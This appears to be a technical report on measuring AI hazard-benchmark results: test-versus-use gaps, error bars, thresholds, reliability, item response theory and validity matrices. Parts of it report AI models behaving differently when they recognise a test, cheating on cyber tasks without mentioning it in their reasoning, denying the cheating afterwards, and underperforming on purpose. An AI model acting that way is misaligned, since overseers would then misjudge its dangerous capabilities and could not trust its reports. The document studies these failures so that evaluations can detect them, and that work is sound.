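Here P_T is the average result in test-like settings, and P_D is the average result on the same tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use. Suppose a model completes 40% of hazardous tasks in a test but would complete 60% in ordinary use. The differential is −20 percentage points. If the developer adds safeguards once a model completes 50% of the tasks, this model will appear to be below that threshold even though it would exceed it in ordinary use.

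An average score cannot show this difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always succeeds in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the other succeeds half the time in both. Both models average 50% over an equal mix of the two settings. A typical hazard benchmark contains only test-like settings, so it estimates P_T and gives no direct information about P_D.

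Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of models' internal activity, which found signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. But a model can represent a setting as a test without behaving differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research found more direct evidence that recognition affects behaviour. When they suppressed reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour became more common. That result concerns deceptive behaviour, so it does not show how much recognition changes scores on tests of hazardous knowledge.

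A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens some claims more than others. If the model honestly completes a difficult task in a test, it can do so under those conditions. A claim that rules out a capability is more vulnerable, because it assumes that the model would do no better elsewhere. Evaluators can check this assumption by repeating the tasks in realistic settings and comparing the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that if no defensible ordinary setting exists, the difference between test and ordinary performance remains undetermined, and evaluators should weaken the claim. A multiple-choice virology exam may have no such setting.

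### Why written reasoning is only partial evidence

A model's written reasoning can reveal a misunderstanding, a refusal or a plan to cheat, but models do not reliably write down why they act. In AISI's cyber tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because it decided for itself when to reason in writing. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

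When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly treat a model's statement that it is in a test as a self-report, which may be useful but does not establish what caused its behaviour.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, since such training could lead a model to hide its intentions. METR also warns that future models that show far fewer faults may have learned to avoid detection.

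Logs of a model's actions are usually better evidence of how it produced its answers than its own explanations. If an agent opened an answer key, the log will record that even if the agent never mentions it. Most written biology and chemistry tests involve no actions to log, so evaluators have to rely more on new questions and on comparisons between versions of the model.

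## Measuring how precise a small, secret test is

A model's score would change if someone repeated the test, even if the questions are sound and the model answers honestly. A different set of questions might suit the model better. The model might answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. If the answers are free text, a second grader might mark them differently. Evaluators need to know how large these changes are likely to be before concluding that a model is below a danger threshold, or that a new version is more capable than the last one.

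### The margin of error on one score

When a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically lies from the true score, which is the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score.

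*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The standard error is therefore √(0.438 × 0.562 / 322), or 0.0276, which gives a margin of about 5.4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 38.4% to 49.2%. The model's lead over the expert average of 22.1% is much larger than this margin.

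Other accounts give a different number of questions, perhaps because they describe another edition of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279 questions, of which 172 need images. The same score would have a margin of error of 5.8 points on all 279 questions and 9.4 points on the 107 without images.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language model tests in general. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many specialised tests are too small for the method. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

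One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, which gives an interval from about 11% to 60%.

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
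| 141 of 322 | 38.4% to 49.2% | 38.5% to 49.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results, each covering 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did much better. So did simple Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then update on the results.

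The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Miller also says the theorem needs a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues do not name a safe minimum. They argue that evaluators should use the better methods everywhere, because they are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. The choice hardly matters for the Virology Capabilities Test, but Bowyer and colleagues are clearly right when a test consists of ten attempts at a cyber task.

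### Separating questions, runs and graders

More runs reduce only part of the error. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (V_q + V_r / K) / n

V_q measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, V_r measures how much its result on a single question varies between runs, and K is the number of runs per question. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_q 1/12 and V_r 1/6. On 322 questions, the margin would be 5.5 points with one run, 3.5 with ten, and 3.2 with an unlimited number, so reducing it below 3.2 would require more questions.

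Running a written test ten times is feasible. Justen (2025) did so with 27 models on each of eight benchmarks in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. But treating ten runs of 322 questions as 3,220 separate questions gives a margin of error of 1.7 points, which is half the correct margin.

Evaluators sometimes try to remove run-to-run variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Miller advises against this. On true-or-false questions, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a question correctly would always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance would always get it wrong. In the example above, V_r would fall to zero but V_q would triple to 1/4, leaving the margin at 5.5 points. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without written reasoning, it is better to record the probability the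 model gives the correct option, which has the same effect as unlimited runs.

Repeated attempts at one task don't show how an agent would do on other tasks. If an agent makes ten attempts at a single simulated network, the uncertainty interval covers only the variation between runs on that network.

Graders are a third source of error. Their random slips average out over many answers, but a strict grader lowers every score. Suppose graders differ in strictness by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the standard error from questions and runs is 2.5 points on 400 questions. With one grader, the total standard error is √(2.5² + 3²), or 3.9 points. Using four times as many questions reduces it only to about 3.3 points, while having four graders mark every answer reduces it to 2.9.

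Estimating how consistently answers are graded requires at least two graders to mark the same answers separately. Their raw agreement can overstate their consistency because some of it happens by chance. If each accepts 20 of 100 answers and they agree on 88, they would have agreed on 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%, by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for chance agreement and here equals (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. These two graders disagree on 12 answers but report the same total score, so evaluators should compare graders' totals as well as their individual marks.

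### Questions that share a source

The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one laboratory procedure are not, because a model that knows the procedure will tend to get them all right. Survey researchers adjust for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per source, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. The margin grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

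In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of questions from two benchmarks. One consists of school mathematics problems, with many versions generated from each template. The scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The value of ρ was about 0.74 for this benchmark, but only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects.

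According to AI Frontiers, 57 virologists helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, an average of 5.6 questions per virologist. If questions by the same virologist were as closely related as the SWE-bench tasks, the margin of error on o3's score would grow from 5.4 to 5.9 points. If they were as similar as the mathematics variants, it would grow to 11.4 points. The true margin is probably closer to 5.9, since experts write separate questions, not copies of a template, but calculating it requires the results for each question.

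When a test has very few sources, its own results are not enough to estimate the correction. Qiu tried estimating the error by resampling whole sources from the test. The intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Taking ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval worked much better. For scores based on average success per attempt, those intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time. On SWE-bench, the results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new system, although individual systems varied widely. A developer with a private test could use the results of its earlier models in the same way.

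### Applying a threshold

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that can answer at least half of all questions of a certain kind. A model that can answer 55% of them will score below 50% on a 100-question test about 13% of the time. If the developer compares the score directly with the threshold, they will not add safeguards in those cases, even though the model needs them.

To rule the capability out, the developer should require the upper end of the interval to be below 50%. With a Wilson interval, that means at most 1 correct answer out of 10, 40 out of 100, or 143 out of 322. To rule it in, the lower end has to be above 50%, which takes at least 60 correct answers out of 100. Scores from 41 to 59 out of 100 are inconclusive. However, on 100 questions this rule would clear a model with a true rate of 45% only about 18% of the time. A developer who wants few missed dangers and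 few false alarms has to write more questions.

Rare successes are even harder to rule out. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is 0.049. So after ten failures, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 26%. The table's limit is slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the risk at each end. To bring the limit below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 failures in a row. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts might be satisfied with a success rate far below 5%.

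### Comparing two models

AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

Fisher's exact test starts from the total of nine successes in 20 attempts and supposes that the two versions are equally capable. If chance alone distributed the nine successes, one version would get three or fewer in

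2 × (10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) / 167,960 = 0.37

of cases. The denominator is the number of ways to choose which nine attempts succeed, and the four terms count those that give the earlier version zero, one, two or three successes. A difference this large would therefore arise by chance 37% of the time, far above the usual 5% limit.

That doesn't show that the versions are equally capable. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. Assuming every success rate is equally likely beforehand, their method gives about a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher true rate. This is moderate evidence of an improvement, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain. To detect a true difference between 30% and 60% with 80% probability, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per version.

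AISI also had evidence from a second range, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never completed. Counting steps would give more information than counting completed attacks, because it would distinguish an agent that fails near the end from one that fails at the start. The earlier version completed an average of 22 of the first range's 32 steps.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. A result of 3 against 6 is not enough to settle that dispute.

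Written tests allow a more precise comparison if both models answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 43 of 100 right and model B gets 53. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a difference of 10 points with a margin of 13.8, so the models could be equal. But suppose both were right on 40 questions, only A on 3 and only B on 13. The standard error of the paired difference is

√((0.16 − 0.10²) / 100) = 0.039

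where 0.16 is the share of questions on which only one model was right. The margin falls to 7.6 points, which excludes zero. An exact test of the 3-to-13 split, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Pairing helps because hard questions lower both scores and the comparison removes that shared effect. Attempts at a cyber range can't be paired in this way, since one model's third attempt has no special connection with another's third.

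Miller's formula for planning a paired comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_d + V_A/K_A + V_B/K_B) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, V_d is the variance between questions in the two models' difference, and the other terms are each model's run-to-run variance divided by its number of runs. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Miller calculates that detecting 3 points without any run-to-run variation takes 969 questions. That calculation uses 1/9 for V_d, but the stated assumptions (evenly spread chances of success and a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. With 322 questions and the run-to-run variance from Miller's earlier example, a comparison could detect about 10 points with one run per question and about 5 points with ten.

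Pairing doesn't make a model's own score more precise, so it can't help with a fixed threshold of 50%. It can help if the developer sets the threshold relative to an earlier model, for example by asking whether a new version is clearly more capable than one already released with certain safeguards.

### Reliability depends on the models

A test can estimate each score fairly precisely and still be unable to rank similar models. Reliability, the repeatable share of the variation in scores, takes account of how different the models are. For questions marked right or wrong, the usual estimate is the Kuder–Richardson formula 20, or KR-20:

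KR-20 = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σp_i(1 − p_i) / s²)

Here k is the number of questions, p_i is the share of models that answer question i correctly, and s² is the variance of the models' total scores. If success on one question were unrelated to success on another, s² would equal the sum in the numerator and the reliability would be about zero. When the same models tend to succeed across questions, the total scores spread out and the reliability rises.

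Suppose a developer gives 100 questions to a mixture of weak and strong models. Half of the models answer each question correctly, so the sum is 100 × 0.25, or 25. If their totals have a standard deviation of 15, KR-20 is 1.01 × (1 − 25/225), or 0.90. The developer then gives the same questions only to recent frontier models. If 80% of these models answer each question correctly, the sum is 100 × 0.16, or 16. If their totals have a standard deviation of 5, KR-20 falls to 1.01 × (1 − 16/25), or 0.36. The random error in each score is slightly smaller, but the models differ so little that this error makes up most of the variation in their totals.

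A published reliability figure is meaningful only with a description of the models tested. Several questions from one source can inflate the figure, because models that know the source answer them all correctly.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when designers make a test k times as long with questions of the same quality:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the length of the test in the frontier example would raise its reliability from 0.36 to 0.53. Reaching 0.90 would take about 16 times as many questions, or 1,600. Researchers can also use the same formula to estimate reliability by splitting a test in half. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.60, the whole test has a reliability of 2 × 0.60 / 1.60, or 0.75.

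Low reliability also weakens every correlation between the test and something else. The expected result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

This effect is called attenuation. Suppose a virology test and another protocol test have a true correlation of 0.80. If their reliabilities are 0.36 and 0.90, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.80 × √(0.36 × 0.90), or about 0.46. Even a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.57. A researcher who ignored attenuation might conclude that the tests measure different capabilities.

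Dividing the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the estimate is unstable when reliability is low and can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If the same lenient grader marks both tests, or both contain questions from the same source, the observed correlation may be too high.

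### Item response theory

A percentage score treats all questions alike, although a question that every model answers correctly can't help to rank them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates the properties of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. Its common two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

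Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. If a is 1.5, a model has an 82% chance when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and an 18% chance when it is one unit below.

Fisher information measures how much a question contributes to the estimate of ability:

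I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, because the evaluator can then least predict the answer. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. An adaptive test therefore chooses the most informative question for the current ability estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

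Two groups applied the method to AI safety benchmarks in 2026. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied six benchmarks, including WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, for which they had results from 29 models. They treated a wrong answer as the safe response, so a model with higher "ability" had less of the hazardous knowledge. In each trial they set ten models aside, estimated the question parameters from the others, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark.

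On WMDP, 78 adaptively chosen questions gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test, using about 94% fewer questions. But 78 random questions gave 0.86, and with 234 questions the correlations were 0.92 for adaptive selection and 0.91 for random selection. Most of the reduction was therefore possible because WMDP has far more questions than are needed to rank a varied set of models. Adaptive selection helped most on AIR-Bench 2024, which tests responses to many kinds of risky request. Six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. The method failed on SafetyBench, where it had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556.

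Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or answer truthfully, and none tests hazardous knowledge. On three, about ten adaptively chosen questions gave an estimate of the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random questions. With 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight.

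Their study also shows how uncertain the question parameters are. They split the models into two halves and estimated the parameters separately in each. The 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half of the models kept only 28% of it in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models left to estimate parameters for WMDP's questions, so their estimates are probably even less certain.

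Item response theory can also help detect deliberate underperformance. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on only some prompts, a check for such patterns flagged at least 80% of the altered runs, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It usually missed models that changed their behaviour uniformly, but comparing those models with their earlier ability estimates caught most of them. The researchers used instructions to change the models' behaviour, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

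For biological hazard tests, it matters more whether a short adaptive test stays precise when a new, stronger model arrives. Neither study shows that it does, and the formula gives a reason to expect that it won't. Take 20 questions with a discrimination of 1.5. If their difficulty matches the model's ability, each has an information of 0.56, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.30. If a new model's ability is three units above their difficulty, it gets 99% of them right, each question's information falls to 0.024, and the standard error grows to 1.4. Matching the original precision would take about 460 such questions. An adaptive test can only choose from questions that have already been written, so it can't solve this problem if none of them are hard enough.

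The parameters may also change. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the parameters describe the questions only in relation to the models studied. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results do not show that the same questions will stay informative for future models. Both groups chose their held-out models at random, so older and newer models were in both parts of the data. A more relevant check would be to estimate the parameters from models released before a certain date and test the short version on later ones. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated scores on a large academic test from 100 questions with an average error under 2%, but it notes that one way of choosing the questions can be unreliable for a model specialised in a particular domain. A model trained heavily on biology would be one example.

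A release decision also needs more than a ranking, because a short test might put ten models in the right order and still place one of them on the wrong side of a threshold. High discrimination doesn't mean that a question measures hazardous knowledge, since a shortcut that only stronger models use can separate them from weaker ones just as sharply. A developer could reasonably use a short adaptive test to monitor versions during training, then run the full test before release.

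### Why secrecy makes precision worse

Developers and evaluators keep many hazard tests private so that models can't learn the answers and attackers can't read the questions. These tests are often small because few experts can write and check the questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from OpenAI, describes 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. It also uses 108 questions adapted from the public ProtocolQA set, on which the median expert among 19 scientists scored 42%. A model that answered 41 of the 108 correctly would score 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 47%. That score alone couldn't show whether the model was worse than the median expert, whose score is also uncertain.

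The number of models is often a tighter limit. Estimating reliability, the design effect and the question parameters requires comparing results across models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could send public questions to 192 models through one commercial service. A developer that did the same with a secret test would disclose the questions to other companies. If it tests only its own models, it may have only a few closely related versions, which are not independent.

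Reusing a test on each new version keeps the questions constant, which is good for paired comparisons, but it also repeats the same sampling error. If the questions happen to be easier than the wider set they represent, every version's score will be too high, and averaging over versions won't correct it. Developers may also start choosing training methods partly by how they affect this test. Its scores can then stop representing performance on other questions, even if no model has seen the answers. Writing new questions for each release would reduce both problems but would weaken comparisons with earlier versions unless some old questions are kept.

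Repeated use also brings results closer to a test's maximum score. In AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks, only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. A model with a true success rate of 61% across such tasks would complete all of six randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time, so the perfect score leaves the true rate quite uncertain. More attempts at the same six tasks would not reduce that uncertainty. AISI limits each model's computing budget partly because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon.

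As a model's score approaches 100%, the margin of error on the score shrinks, but the uncertainty about the model's ability grows. Two models that score 98% and 99% may have very different abilities, but the test has too few hard questions to show the difference. A developer who reports only the margin of error will therefore make the test look more precise as it becomes less useful for comparing models.

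Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, and from a percentage and a question count they can calculate little more than the simple standard error. They can't calculate the effect of questions sharing a source, the differences between graders, or the precision gained by comparing models on the same questions. Developers could publish most of this information without revealing a question. Miller recommends reporting the number of question groups, adjusted standard errors and paired differences between models. For a hazard test, it would also help to report the number of runs per question, the agreement between graders, and the test's reliability and the models used to estimate it.

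## Checking whether tests of the same hazard agree

If two tests of biological hazard measure the same capability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But a high correlation isn't enough to show that the tests measure the same capability. Scores on two multiple-choice exams could also correlate because some models are better than others at answering multiple-choice questions.

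Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. They treated each test as a combination of a trait, which is what its designer wants to measure, and a method, which is how the test measures it. A researcher who measures several traits, each by several methods, can correlate every pair of tests and see whether the trait or the method affects the scores more. They called the table of these correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

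Most of the matrices found in earlier research were discouraging. In a 1934 study, classmates rated schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the children took a word-association test of the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected the classmates' overall opinion of each child.

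Tests can also fail by agreeing too closely with tests of something else. Three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a mental alertness test that used different methods. There was therefore little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

### An invented matrix for three hazards

For hazard benchmarks, the traits could be biological, chemical and cyber capability, and the methods could be multiple-choice, free-text and agentic formats. The table below shows invented correlations across a set of AI models. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and bold marks pairs of tests that cover the same hazard in different formats.

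| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biology, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| 2. Chemistry, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | | | | | | |
| 3. Cyber, multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.88) | | | | | | |
| 4. Biology, free text | **0.70** | 0.42 | 0.42 | (0.85) | | | | | |
| 5. Chemistry, free text | 0.42 | **0.50** | 0.42 | 0.49 | (0.78) | | | | |
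| 6. Cyber, free text | 0.42 | 0.42 | **0.65** | 0.49 | 0.49 | (0.84) | | | |
| 7. Biology, agentic | **0.64** | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0.67** | 0.39 | 0.39 | (0.82) | | |
| 8. Chemistry, agentic | 0.39 | **0.46** | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0.53** | 0.39 | 0.54 | (0.75) | |
| 9. Cyber, agentic | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0.64** | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0.67** | 0.52 | 0.54 | (0.86) |

The multiple-choice biology test correlates at 0.70 and 0.64 with the other two biology tests. Campbell and Fiske require these correlations to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations with tests that differ in both hazard and format, which are about 0.4. These correlations should also exceed those with multiple-choice tests of other hazards, which are 0.60 and 0.55. The biology test meets all three criteria.

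The multiple-choice chemistry test agrees less with the other chemistry tests, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.46, than with the biology and cyber tests that share its format, where the correlation is 0.60. Its scores therefore predict how models do on other multiple-choice tests better than how they do on chemistry tests in other formats. This problem is not visible in the averages for the whole matrix, which are 0.61 for tests of the same hazard and 0.54 for tests in the same format. If those averages were reversed, the tests would mainly be measuring format.

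Campbell and Fiske also want the correlations among traits to follow a similar pattern in every format. If biology scores correlate much more strongly with chemistry scores than with cyber security scores in multiple-choice tests, they should also do so in agentic tests. The three hazards in the table are about equally correlated, so this requirement isn't very informative here.

Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the social intelligence data so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary became the traits and social content became the method. Similarly, coding skill is part of what an agentic cyber test should measure, but in an agentic biology test it may be largely a feature of the format. A high correlation between agentic biology and agentic cyber scores could therefore come from coding skill alone.

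Even a good result in this matrix wouldn't show whether the biology tests measure hazardous biology or biology in general. Campbell and Fiske point out that researchers can distinguish a trait only from the other traits in the matrix, which here are chemistry and cyber. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to add tests of harmless biology, such as ecology, in the same three formats.

If the biology tests disagreed, one or all of the formats might be flawed, or biological hazard might not be a single capability. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models did well on the two ABC-Bench tasks with plenty of published instructions but worse on evading DNA screening, which has no published protocol. All three tasks share a hazard and an agentic format, but they seem to need different skills.

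### What the published scores can fill in

No full matrix of this kind appears to have been published for hazard tests. Justen's results for 27 models on eight benchmarks cover only biology. But researchers have used the method on language models for other purposes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses it to compare two personality questionnaires.

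The *Beam Model Technical Report* comes closest for hazards. It compares Beam, an open model from Reflection, with 12 other open models. Its tests cover five of the nine combinations of hazard and format in the invented matrix: biology in all three formats, multiple-choice chemistry and agentic cyber security. These would give ten correlations, but only three would compare the same hazard across formats, and two would compare different hazards within a format. The report gives scores and rankings but doesn't calculate the correlations.

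Beam's own results suggest that agreement among the biology tests may be limited.

| Biology test | Format | Beam's score | Beam's rank of 13 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Choose all correct statements | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 61% | 1st | 31% |
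| World-Class Biology | Free text | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | Agentic | 82.1% | 11th | None given |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | Agentic | 27.9% | 11th | None given |

One model's ranks can't show how well the tests correlate, and some ranks depend on tiny differences in score. Only one percentage point separated the top five models on the 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so chance could easily have changed their order. The scoring rule can also change a model's rank. Beam was 11th on screening evasion by average score but fifth when Reflection counted each model's best of three attempts.

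The tests are also not fully independent. The same three models marked the free-text biology answers and the screening attempts, and all three were among the models tested. A grader that gives higher marks to a certain style could raise the same models' scores on both tests. The personality study reduced this risk by having no model rate responses from its own provider's models.

Most published tables of benchmark scores have large gaps. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a collection of scores for 83 models on 49 benchmarks, with only 33.8% of the entries filled in. If the gaps were random, two benchmarks would have scores for only about 9 models in common (0.338² × 83).

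### Agreement among general benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, across 17 general benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method). The median correlation was 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, agreed only slightly more (a median of 0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

Some of these correlations are very uncertain, because Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. Two unrelated tests that share five models would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

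In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of format directly. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, then excluded four that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how the models formatted their answers. They labelled the other 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure. These benchmarks don't cover every concept in every format, so the researchers estimated how strongly a shared concept or a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks.

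A shared format predicted a higher correlation more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model marked the benchmark, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

In one study, the accuracy score from the BBQ benchmark, a commonly reported measure of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", which a model might miss because of either poor reasoning or bias.

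Desai and colleagues use safety concepts, such as refusal and bias, that don't separate biological, chemical and cyber hazards. They acknowledge that low agreement may also mean that a concept has several parts. The format result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between two multiple-choice hazard tests, or two tests with the same automated grader, as strong evidence that they measure the same hazard.

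### Why AI models agree so easily

AI models have improved at many things at once, and this alone can make unrelated tests agree. Suppose the average score on each of two tests is 30% for models released in one year, 50% the next year and 70% the year after. Within each year, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the two tests are unrelated. Across all three years, the tests will correlate at

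266.7 / (266.7 + 25) = 0.91

where 266.7 is the variance between the yearly averages and 25 is the variance within a year. Even so, a model's release year would predict its score on either test better than its score on the other test would.

Epoch AI gives a real example of such a wide range, with scores on METR's time-horizon tasks for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Scores on tests of different hazards can rise together for the same reason. In *Safetywashing* (2024), all three parts of WMDP correlated at 0.81 or more with general capability.

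Models are also related to one another, because a developer often builds several from the same base model or trains them on much of the same data, so they share strengths and weaknesses. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts genetic distance to measure how closely language models are related. On average, this distance predicted about 48% of the differences between models' scores on a benchmark.

Related models therefore provide less evidence than their number suggests. For a rough estimate, if n models come in families of m, and the scores of two models in a family correlate at ρ_x on one test and ρ_y on the other, the number of independent models they are worth is

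n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_y)

If 20 models come from families of four, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8 on both tests, the effective sample size is 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.64), or about 7.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for the effect of time is to compare models from one period. But if the models are too similar, the correlation between tests will fall even if the tests measure the same thing. For example, if two tests correlate at 0.80 across a varied set of models, choosing models with half the spread on one test would lower the expected correlation to about 0.55. Campbell and Fiske warned about this narrowing, which also lowers the tests' reliability and so weakens the observed correlation further. A fall of this size therefore doesn't show that the original agreement was only an effect of time.

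Evaluators can handle related models by keeping only one from each family. They should repeat the analysis with different choices, since the result may depend on which model they keep. Desai and colleagues instead kept all their models and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole families. This uses more of the data and gives a more realistic margin of error, but it doesn't remove a correlation caused by differences between families.

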